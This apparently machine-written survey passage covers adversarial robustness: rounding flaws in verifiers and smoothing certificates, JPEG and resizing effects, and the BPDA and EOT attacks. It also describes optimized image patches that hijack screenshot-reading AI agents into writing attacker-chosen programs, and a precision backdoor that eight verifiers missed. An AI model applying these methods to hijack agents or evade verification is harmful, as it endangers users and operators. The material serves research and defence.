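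They ran the network on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five implementations of the same convolution layers. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an adversarial example where MIPVerify had ruled one out. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates without darkening the images. They altered a test image in small steps until its label changed, measured the length of the perturbation, and tested whether a verifier would certify that no perturbation of that length could change the label. A correct verifier would never certify this. β-CROWN did so for 53 of 2,078 MNIST images on a network with a single hidden neuron, and a mixed-integer verifier did so for 1,531 of 9,671 images on a more ordinary network with 100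 hidden neurons.

Some of these failures may come from errors in measuring the perturbation. Jin and colleagues calculated its length in floating-point arithmetic, which can slightly underestimate it. On linear classifiers, they also tried a stricter test that uses an upper bound on the true length, and the highest success rate on MNIST fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not apply the stricter test to neural networks.

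Neither study shows a guarantee failing for an image that can be stored with whole-number pixel values. The random changes in Jia and Rinard's last step are at most 0.0000002 per pixel, about one twenty-thousandth of the gap between neighbouring whole pixel values. Requiring whole values leaves far fewer images for which such a small error could matter, but doesn't rule it out.

The constraints do not protect a proof of robustness against a network built to exploit rounding. Szász and colleagues added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to an MNIST network and used its output to switch the network's behaviour. The network labelled 98.11% of ordinary test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 digits, each time with a backdoor for a precision other than the verifier's own. None of the ten configurations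 detected it. This is a serious problem for anyone who certifies networks from untrusted suppliers, but much less serious for developers who check their own.

### Repairing the guarantee

Jia and Rinard warn that no fixed margin between the verified budget and the claimed one, such as verifying 0.1 to claim 0.09999, is safe for every network. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers on which attacks still worked even after the researchers reduced the certified radius by 0.1.

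A better method tracks the rounding error with intervals. Whenever a result falls between two numbers that the computer can represent, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. When Jin and colleagues calculated radii for random linear classifiers this way, their attack's success rate dropped to zero.

An interval that contains the exact result may not contain the result that the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic can miss the computed result if the hardware adds numbers in a different order from the verifier, as graphics processors often do. The guarantee holds if the order, precision and rounding rules are fixed and the verifier follows them. They don't offer a verifier that works without these assumptions, and they expect that one would need too much computation to be practical.

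Jia and Rinard also consider exact solvers, which would be slow and would only apply to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic. Another suggestion is to make the network's own numbers discrete. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the computer's error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. This protects the guarantee by removing small errors, in the same way that rounding pixel values undoes many attacks.

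### Time limits for verifiers

Verifiers also need a compute budget. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest rules of this annual competition. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits can total at most six hours, which allows, for example, six problems of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes.

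A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout, an error or an answer of "unknown" scores zero, and speed earns no bonus. Guessing gains points only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right, so a timeout is usually better than a guess.

The organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The input must now lie exactly within the region, while the network's output may miss the required condition by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needs this allowance still earns full points, but it can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. The rules don't separately require whole pixel values.

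Unlike stopping an attack too early, stopping a verifier too early makes the model look less robust if the evaluator counts only proofs. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 60 of 100 images, finds counterexamples for 25 and runs out of time on 15. Robust accuracy is then between 60% and 75% for real-valued inputs. If ten of the counterexamples fail after rounding to whole-number pixel values, those images are unresolved too, and the range for whole-number inputs is 60% to 85%.

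### Certification by random noise

Randomised smoothing produces guarantees without analysing the network's internals. It adds random noise to an image many times, asks the network to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the correct label's share of the votes is at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. In practice, p is an estimate from perhaps 100,000 samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

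This theorem does not take the pixel range into account. At σ = 0.5, noise pushes a mid-grey pixel below 0 or above 1 about 32% of the time, and a white pixel slightly more than half the time. The network therefore has to label images with out-of-range pixels, and the guarantee covers perturbations that leave the range as well as those that stay within it. The guarantee still holds if the noisy copies are clipped, because the theorem applies to any classifier, including one that clips its input first.

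The network's own rounding is harmless for the same reason, provided that earlier inputs don't affect its answers. Adding the noise, however, also involves rounding. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploited this with a classifier that checks whether

(x − a) + a = x

for a fixed pixel value a. In exact arithmetic this is always true. In floating-point arithmetic it is almost always true if x came from adding noise to a, but often false if x came from another value. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a. The value 0, only 0.82 away, got the other label.

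They extended this to whole CIFAR-10 images, again with classifiers built for the purpose. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by one level changed the smoothed label, although the L2 distance was below 0.09 and the certified radius was about 3.8. Both images can be stored with whole-number pixel values, so restricting inputs to such values isn't enough to make the guarantee hold.

Voráček and Hein's repair uses noisy pixel values rounded to integers between −k and 255 + k, where k = 1,530 leaves plenty of room outside the pixel range. They calculate the probability of each integer accurately and sample the integers directly, rather than adding noise and then rounding, so no uncontrolled rounding occurs. If the noise is reused across images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 without the repair. Certified accuracy hardly changed for the ordinary networks they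 tested, which suggests that false certificates are rare unless someone designs a network to produce them.

### Exact guarantees from whole pixel values

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, use whole-number pixel values to remove the sampling. For each pixel value, their method draws a threshold s between 0 and 2λ, where λ is a setting of at least 0.5. If s is below 1, it splits the pixel range in two, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the part it falls in. A pixel at 0.2 becomes 0.3 if s = 0.6, and 0.55 if s = 0.1. If s is 1 or more, the pixel becomes 0.5. Unlike added noise, this never produces a value outside the range.

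Two versions of a pixel give different results only if the threshold falls between them. If they differ by |δᵢ|, the probability of this is |δᵢ| / 2λ. Adding these probabilities over the image shows that the chance of any difference is at most

‖δ‖₁ / 2λ

so the average score for a label can't change by more than this either. If λ = 2 and the two highest average scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the label is safe against any perturbation with an L1 size below 1.4. At that size, the higher score could fall by at most 0.35 and the lower one rise by at most 0.35, which would make them equal.

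The argument still works if the thresholds for different pixels depend on each other, so a single random choice can determine them all. For 8-bit images, thresholds halfway between neighbouring levels are enough. With λ = 2, that leaves 1,020 choices, so the method can run the network on every one and calculate the average exactly, without sampling error. This takes about a hundredth as many runs as the usual 100,000 samples. Levine and Feizi report substantially larger L1 guarantees than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

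This exact version covers only images that can be stored with whole-number pixel values. An attacker who could feed fractional values directly into the model might put two pixel values on either side of a threshold with a change far smaller than one level, and the bound would no longer hold.

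## What happens to a valid image on its way to the model

Software often resizes, crops or recompresses an image file before the model receives it. These steps can change the perturbation, so an attack can meet every constraint on the file and still fail.

### From file to input

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) describe a typical sequence for OverFeat, an early network for photographs, in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They scaled each picture until its shorter side was 256 pixels, cut out the central 221 by 221 square, and standardised the values by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. The table shows what these and other common steps do to an 8-bit file.

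| Step | What it does to pixel values | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a PNG file | restores the stored values | whole numbers |
| Decoding a JPEG file | rebuilds pixels from frequency coefficients, then rounds and clips them | whole numbers, often not the ones before saving |
| Resizing | replaces pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours | whole numbers if the software rounds back to 8 bits, otherwise fractions |
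| Cropping | discards the edges | unchanged |
| Recompressing as JPEG | rounds the frequency coefficients again | whole numbers once decoded |
| Dividing by 255 | changes the scale to 0 to 1 | multiples of 1/255 if they were whole before |
| Standardising | shifts and stretches the scale | fractions, some negative or above 1 |

The last two steps only change the units. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −2, white becomes 2 and the gap between adjacent pixel levels becomes about 0.016. Each value still corresponds to one of the 256 levels.

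Resizing can produce values that fall between the levels of an 8-bit image. If the software converts the image to fractions before resizing it, neighbouring pixels of 128 and 129 can average to 128.5, and the model receives 128.5/255. Guarantees that rely on whole pixel values, such as Levine and Feizi's exact certificates, wouldn't cover an input resized this way.

### Halving an image

Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 100, and the software halves the image's width by averaging each pair.

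| Change to the two pixels | Values in the file | Average | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 101, 99 | 100 | 100 |
| +1, 0 | 101, 100 | 100.5 | 100 or 101, depending on the rounding rule |
| +1, +1 | 101, 101 | 101 | 101 |

The file in the first row differs from the original at both pixels, but the model receives the same values as it would without the attack. In the last row, the whole change reaches the model. Halving the height as well averages four pixels at a time, so a one-level change to a single pixel becomes a quarter of a level and usually disappears if the software rounds.

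An attacker can avoid this by supplying a file that already has the model's input size, as entrants did in the 2017 competition, or can include the resizing in the search. When the model receives only the average of two pixels, the gradient is the same for both, so a sign step moves them in the same direction and never produces the useless +1, −1 pattern.

### JPEG compression

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether JPEG compression undoes an attack that was not designed to withstand it. They applied the fast gradient sign method to ImageNet's validation images, changing pixel values by 1, 5 or 10 levels, and compressed the results at JPEG quality 75. The table shows the share of images that OverFeat labelled correctly.

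| Perturbation | Before compression | After compression | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – | – |
| 1 level | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Compression reversed most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but little from the largest. To test whether any change of the same size would help as much, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes compression had made to the one-level images, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the attacked images instead of compressing them. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the benefit of compression depends on the structure of the changes it makes.

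*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the recovery mainly to the loss of high-frequency content (rapid variation between neighbouring pixels). The +1, −1 pattern above is an extreme example. JPEG2000 restored more accuracy than JPEG, especially at high compression rates.

The size of the perturbation in the one-level result is somewhat uncertain. Dziugaite and colleagues list standardisation before the attack in their procedure. If they measured the perturbation on the standardised scale, 1/255 would be less than half a pixel level, and rounding alone could have erased it, without JPEG. However, they remark that the noise becomes apparent at 5 and 10, which suggests that they meant pixel levels.

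Kurakin and colleagues tested changes of up to 16 levels on 1,000 images. JPEG compression, blur and random noise undid as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks that used many steps, but none of the three undid every attack. Changing the brightness or contrast undid under 5% of attacks by the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, and under 20% of attacks that aimed for the label the model gave the lowest probability.

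None of these attacks accounted for the JPEG compression, which is hard to include in a gradient-based attack. Its rounding usually cancels tiny changes, so the gradient through the compression step is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this by compressing the image normally, running the network on the result, and then pretending that the compression step had changed nothing when they compute the gradient:

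∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Here g is the compression and f is the network. The approximation is reasonable because a compressed picture looks much like the original. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors matter less over many steps. This method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

They applied this to five image-processing defences, including JPEG compression. The strongest of the five had kept over 60% accuracy against earlier attacks. The new attack reduced that to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time. The text gives the perturbation's root-mean-square size as 0.05 (almost 13 levels), but the summary table gives 0.005 (1.3 levels). The smaller figure is probably right, since it fits the 1% relative size also given in the text.

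### Coarse rounding as a defence

If rounding to 256 levels can undo some attacks, rounding to far fewer might undo more. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes this as a defence, on the hypothesis that most of the 256 levels aren't needed to recognise a picture and mainly give attackers more ways to alter it. A system can also run the model on the original and rounded versions of an image and flag it if the predictions differ a lot. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that this detected Carlini-Wagner attacks with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

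To reduce a pixel value x between 0 and 1 to k levels, the defence computes

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With k = 8, the allowed values are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, about 36 ordinary pixel levels apart. Suppose an attack may change each value by 8/255, or 0.031. A pixel at 0.30 rounds to 0.286, and still does after rising to 0.331. But a pixel at 0.35 also rounds to 0.286, and when the attack raises it to 0.381, it rounds to 0.429. The model sees a change of 0.143, more than four times what the attacker was allowed to make.

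Coarse rounding therefore erases changes to pixel values in the middle of an interval and magnifies changes to values near its edges. With eight levels and this budget, 44% of the range from 0 to 1 is close enough to an edge for the attacker to push a value across it. With two levels, this share falls to 6%, but the picture loses most of its detail.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured this trade-off on five datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. They attacked with BPDA, but computed gradients by replacing the rounding with a smooth curve of similar shape instead of ignoring it. The table shows results for ordinary networks not trained on rounded images.

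| Dataset and L∞ budget | Levels | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 | 99.2% | 0% |
| | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| GTSRB, 8/255 | 256 | 97.4% | 7.8% |
| | 8 | 95.1% | 18.3% |
| | 2 | 61.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 256 | 94.5% | 27.5% |
| | 8 | 88.1% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 50.8% | 24.4% |

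Two levels suit MNIST because its pixels are mostly black or white. An attack that can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 leaves it below 0.5, so the pixel rounds back to black. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures in the same format, two levels cut normal accuracy from 91.2% to 77.2%, and robust accuracy was only 38.1%. The ImageNet attack was a single step of one level, so a longer search would probably have lowered the ImageNet figures.

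Retraining the network on CIFAR-10 images rounded to two levels raised robust accuracy to 46.4%, with 80.4% accuracy without an attack. But adversarial training without rounding reached 45.5% robust accuracy against changes four times as large, with 87.3% accuracy without an attack. Adding coarse rounding to the adversarially trained network gained less than two points.

Chen and colleagues also chose the levels from the most common colours in each dataset's training images. With 300 colours on ImageNet, robust accuracy was 34.8%, still only seven percentage points higher than without rounding.

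Chen and colleagues argue that good levels must be far enough apart that an attack can't move a pixel from one to the next, and that there must be enough of them to represent the picture. Both are possible only if the original pixel values form well-separated clusters. For that ideal case, they prove that the defence works. Suppose the clusters' true centres are 16 units apart, ordinary noise moves a pixel by at most 2 units, and the learned levels are at most 1 unit off. After an attack of up to 5 units, a pixel is still at most 8 units from its own level, and no other level is closer. Photographs don't fit this case because their pixel values are spread over the whole range, so some are always near the boundary between two levels.

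Coarse rounding stopped earlier attacks because the rounding function is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction in which to move a pixel. BPDA defeats this defense by computing the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. With two levels, for example, a pixel at 0.45 rounds to 0. If the gradient at 0 is positive, a brighter pixel should raise the loss, so the attack moves the pixel to 0.46, then 0.47. The model's input stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, when it jumps to 1.

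The same approach worked against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten positions, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The defence's developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The combination may have done worse than adversarial training alone because the developers had trained the network against a weaker attack.

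### Printed and photographed images

Printing an image and photographing it changes the pixels far more than saving it to a file does. The attacker can't know the exact lighting, angle or camera noise in advance.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether attacks on Inception v3 would still work after the altered images were printed and photographed, without special preparation. They printed original and altered images side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software found QR codes in the corners of each sheet, corrected the perspective and cropped each picture back to its original size. Each experiment used 102 images.

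They report a destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that photographing the image undid. An attack was successful if the model labelled the image correctly before it and wrongly after it, and it was undone if the model labelled the photograph correctly. They used two sets of images. One was random, and the other contained only images on which the attack had worked and the model was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer.

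| Attack | Budget (levels) | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The one-step method, the crudest attack, survived best, as it did with rounding. Using only adversarial images that the model misclassified with high confidence helped the one-step method but generally hurt the others. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that a camera doesn't preserve.

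Photography alone also causes errors, so not every surviving mistake is due to the attack. Among the chosen images in the first row, the model labelled 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 5.1% of the attacked ones, so the attack still had a large effect. In the last row, it labelled 92.2% of the unaltered photographs and 93.1% of the attacked ones correctly, so the destruction rate of 93% there means the attack had no measurable effect left.

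*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the same measure while varying the distance between the camera and the picture. Moving the camera changes the pattern of pixels that the model receives, which severely disrupted most attacks, but these attacks were not designed for a moving camera.

### Searching over many viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that expects such changes. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), looks for an image that works on average over a chosen range of transformations:

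maximise E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ] over x′

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation with some added noise, E is the average over all such transformations, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and λ controls how strongly the attack penalizes a large change. At each step, the attack draws several transformations, computes a gradient through each and updates the image using the average gradient.

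In the halving example, suppose the model receives the image at full width half the time and at half width otherwise. At full width, the change (+1, −1) raises the attacker's objective by 5 and (+1, +1) raises it by 1. At half width, (+1, −1) has no effect and (+1, +1) raises the objective by 6. The averages are 2.5 for (+1, −1) and 3.5 for (+1, +1), so EOT selects (+1, +1), although an attack computed from the full-width image alone would select (+1, −1).

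For flat images, the transformations were rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, scaling, shifting, changes in brightness, and noise. Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations. Inception v3 gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time. It labelled the original images correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

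They then altered the surface patterns of ten computer models of objects, with 20 target labels for each, and rendered them from random viewpoints. The classifier assigned the target label to 83.4% of views on average, though the rate varied widely between objects. Finally, they 3D-printed two objects in colour and photographed each 100 times from many angles.

| Printed object | Attacker's label | Photos with that label | Photos with another wrong label | Photos with the correct label |
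|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The printer reproduced colours poorly, so the attack had to allow for random colour errors. Two objects are enough to show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. Attacks that must work across a wider range of transformations generally need larger perturbations, and some of the alterations were noticeable. The attack may also fail under conditions outside the range the attacker chose.

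EOT also defeats defences that transform images at random. One defence resized each 299 by 299 image to a random size below 331 pixels and placed it at a random position on a 331 by 331 background. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack on every possible size and position as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead sampled sizes and positions, and accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

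### Agents that read screenshots

These experiments date from 2016 to 2018 and mostly concern classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Some newer systems control a computer by taking screenshots and passing them to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Software then carries out the mouse clicks or commands in that output.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents of this kind built on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open family of models from 2024. The attacker chooses a program and tries to make the model write it exactly. The attacker controls only a patch, such as a picture in a social media post, which covered about one-seventh of the screen. The agent first marks buttons and other elements with numbered boxes, and most of the agents must then resize the screenshot to fit the model.

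Their attack is a version of PGD that accounts for most of the steps in this path. After every PGD update, it removes changes outside the patch, rounds the rest to whole levels, and enforces the L∞ budget and the pixel range, so every patch it produces is valid as part of an 8-bit screenshot. It accounts for the resizing with a differentiable approximation.

A patch computed for a single request and a single screenshot always worked on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, much as EOT averages over viewpoints. On new requests and screenshots, these patches always succeeded if the model picked its most likely next word each time, and succeeded 75% to 90% of the time if it sampled words according to their probabilities.

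Optimizing one patch took up to 28,000 steps, each on a batch of eight pairs of requests and screenshots, or about 224,000 gradients in total. The attacker can do all of this in advance, so a limit on response time would not prevent it.

Success was lower when more of the path changed. With different software for marking the screen elements, the patches worked 40% to 98% of the time under the most-likely-word setting. They worked 42% to 67% of the time when the agent had reached a new screenshot of the social media site after several actions. A patch optimised for three Llama models together worked on all three but did not transfer well to a fourth Llama model.

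In the test with several actions, Aichberger and colleagues inserted the patch into the screenshots once the agent had reached the site, so the result doesn't account for any compression or scaling that a website might apply to an uploaded picture. They suggest recompression, random cropping and blurring as partial defences, but leave open how much these would help or would harm the agent's normal work. The earlier results on classifiers suggest that such defences would work better against attackers who don't expect them.

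*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation by Wu and colleagues in which attacks that changed less than 5% of a webpage's pixels succeeded 67% of the time against web-browsing agents. Letting the agents reason for longer sometimes made the attacks more successful.

*AgentHijack* (2026) also optimises one patch over a set of screenshots and several models. The attacker wants to control what happens on the computer, but gradients can't pass through the software that carries out the commands, so the attack trains the patch to make the model produce a chosen piece of text instead. The training objective limits the patch's L∞ size but doesn't itself require whole-number pixel values, so the patch may need rounding before anyone can post it as an image.

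## Whether valid attacks represent real inputs

An attack that keeps every pixel value whole and in range produces an image that a file can store, but a deployed model may never receive anything like it. Three properties of an input need separating:

- It is valid if a file of the kind the system accepts can hold it.
- It is natural if it resembles the data that the system normally receives.
- It is attainable if a real attacker could produce it and get it to the model.

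A valid image need not be natural. If a program sets each of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input to a random whole number from 0 to 255, the result is a valid PNG file that anyone could upload, but it looks like television static. Nearly all valid images look like this, so validity is very weak evidence that an image is natural.

| Input | Valid? | Natural? | Attainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
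| Random whole-number pixel values | yes | no | yes |
| A photograph with changes of 0.3 levels, kept as fractions | no | looks it | only on the attacker's own copy of the model |
| A photograph with whole-level changes that depend on a secret model's gradients | yes | nearly | not without access to the model |
| A photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground | yes | yes | yes |

A perturbed photograph can also resemble its original without looking natural. *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* (Clements and Lao, 2022) distinguishes composition (keeping the defining elements of the original) from fidelity (having the characteristics of natural images). Norm limits preserve composition fairly well, but not fidelity. For example, an attack can leave a sky recognisable but cover it with coloured speckle that a camera would not record.

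Clements and Lao changed PGD to put less of the perturbation where it would show, such as in smooth areas, while still obeying a norm limit. They asked 86 people to rate the images from 1 (best) to 5. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, ordinary PGD scored 3.87 and three versions of the new method scored 2.90 to 2.99. On an ordinary ImageNet network, PGD scored 2.24 and the new method scored 1.58 to 1.94. Scores were probably worse on the adversarially trained model because fooling it takes larger changes, although the difference between the two datasets may also have contributed.

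Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples come from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, and Serban and colleagues describe both views. If they do, a camera could in principle record one by chance, so the model's mistakes would matter even without an attacker. If they lie outside that distribution, someone probably has to make them.

### Who can choose the numbers

The earlier dispute over fractional pixel values depends on who can put numbers directly into a model. Kurakin and colleagues include this kind of access in a general list of attack types, not in the rules of the 2017 competition. In their example, someone designs a PNG file to be misread and uploads it to a web service, perhaps to get spam past a filter.

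Bonnet and colleagues object that an outsider can only submit a file. They argue that a file designed to be misread attacks the image loader (the software that decodes files) rather than the classifier, and that programmers already have ways to prevent such attacks. Resizing inside the system can still produce fractional pixel values, but the attacker can only influence them through the file.

They also seem right, as far as security is concerned, that the pixel range wouldn't limit an attacker with direct access. Someone who can write 0.5012 directly into a model's input can write 40 just as easily, and could probably change the model's answer too.

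There is still a mathematical reason to keep the pixel range but drop the whole-number requirement. Gradient steps need a continuous region to move through, and the box from 0 to 1 is the smallest convex region that contains every storable image. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The box is therefore a sensible place to search or measure distances, even though it also contains images an attacker can't send.

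The PNG file format is a more practical exception because it also allows 16 bits per value, which gives 257 steps for each ordinary pixel level. If a service kept that precision, an attacker could deliver a change of 0.3 levels almost exactly, but still couldn't make a pixel brighter than white. A service that converts uploads to 8 bits would prevent such fractional changes. The right whole-number constraint therefore depends on the files a system accepts and the precision it keeps.

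Of the 25 papers that Bonnet and colleagues reviewed, only three clearly worked with whole pixel values, and two of those attacked cameras with printed patches or patterns on a screen. They also point out that defence papers measure normal accuracy on images with whole pixel values and robustness on images with fractional ones, so the two figures describe different kinds of input.

### Records that contradict themselves

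Any combination of allowed pixel values is a valid image. In tabular data, where each row describes one case and each column one feature, rules often link the columns, so a combination of individually allowed values can be invalid.

Suppose a network intrusion detection system, which watches traffic for signs of an attack, describes each connection by three features. An attacker's search proposes a small change to each one:

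| Feature | Original | Proposed by the attack | After actually sending one more packet of 60 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 4,990 | 5,060 |
| Mean packet size in bytes | 500 | 510 | 460 |

No traffic could produce this record, even though every proposed value is whole and within a plausible range. Eleven packets with a mean size of 510 bytes would total 5,610 bytes, not 4,990. Clipping and rounding can't fix this because they treat each value separately. The attacker has to change the traffic itself, which then determines the features. Here, adding a packet lowers the mean by 40 bytes, although the attacker wanted to raise it by 10.

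*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites these links between features as one reason gradient-based attacks are impractical against intrusion detection. It adds that outsiders can't see the model's gradients and that operators don't design these systems for outsiders to query. As in the image dispute, the attacker's access matters. An attacker who broke into the software that calculates the features could insert the contradictory record, but one who can only send traffic could not.

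Attacks that respect realistic limits can still do harm. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested detectors of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, against 12 attacks that made their changes at different points in the system. The realistic attacks worsened detection by 3% to 10%, a statistically significant drop, and required few resources. *SpacePhish* describes some detectors as "immune" to the most realistic attacks, but the p-value of 0.22 means only that the test found no clear effect, which doesn't show that there was none.

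### Why an attacker would keep the change small

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question the perturbation budget. They found well over fifty papers on defences that use the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm limit. They then looked for real situations in which an attacker would have to follow these rules.

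| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Only fool the system | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Carry some kind of content | spam, or malware that still works |
| Look like an ordinary input | a disguise that gets a banned person past a camera without alerting the guards |
| Keep the content of a particular original | an illegal stream of a boxing match that evades copyright detection |
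| Be indistinguishable from a particular original | no compelling example found |

Gilmer and colleagues found no case that required an attack to be subtle, though subtlety may help an attacker, for example by letting them escape notice for longer. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has no need to hide changes to the video, because viewers will put up with cropping or a large border. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

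They also object that norms are a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes so many pixel values that it is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST model, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They ignored the budget and changed only background pixels, which they defined as those more than two pixels from any bright part of the digit. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It didn't use the model's gradients or training data, and it needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

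An attacker may not need to change the image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images make this easier. For example, rounding CIFAR-10 images to eight levels more than tripled the chance that an ordinary network would misclassify an image the attacker had not altered.

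Serban and colleagues found that very few papers that claim security consequences describe a concrete threat model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

### What attackers have done in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held over 1,600 reports. Searching it for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the work, Apruzzese (2023) says the database contained no evidence of real incidents caused by adversarial examples. However, the database only includes failures that someone noticed and reported, and subtle perturbations are hard to notice.

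Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to analyse screenshots of webpages. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. They counted the tricks on those 100 pages, some of which used more than one:

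| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like blurring and cropping for decades to stop software from reading the text on a page. Anyone with basic image-editing software could make most of these edits, and many of them would far exceed the usual L∞ budgets.

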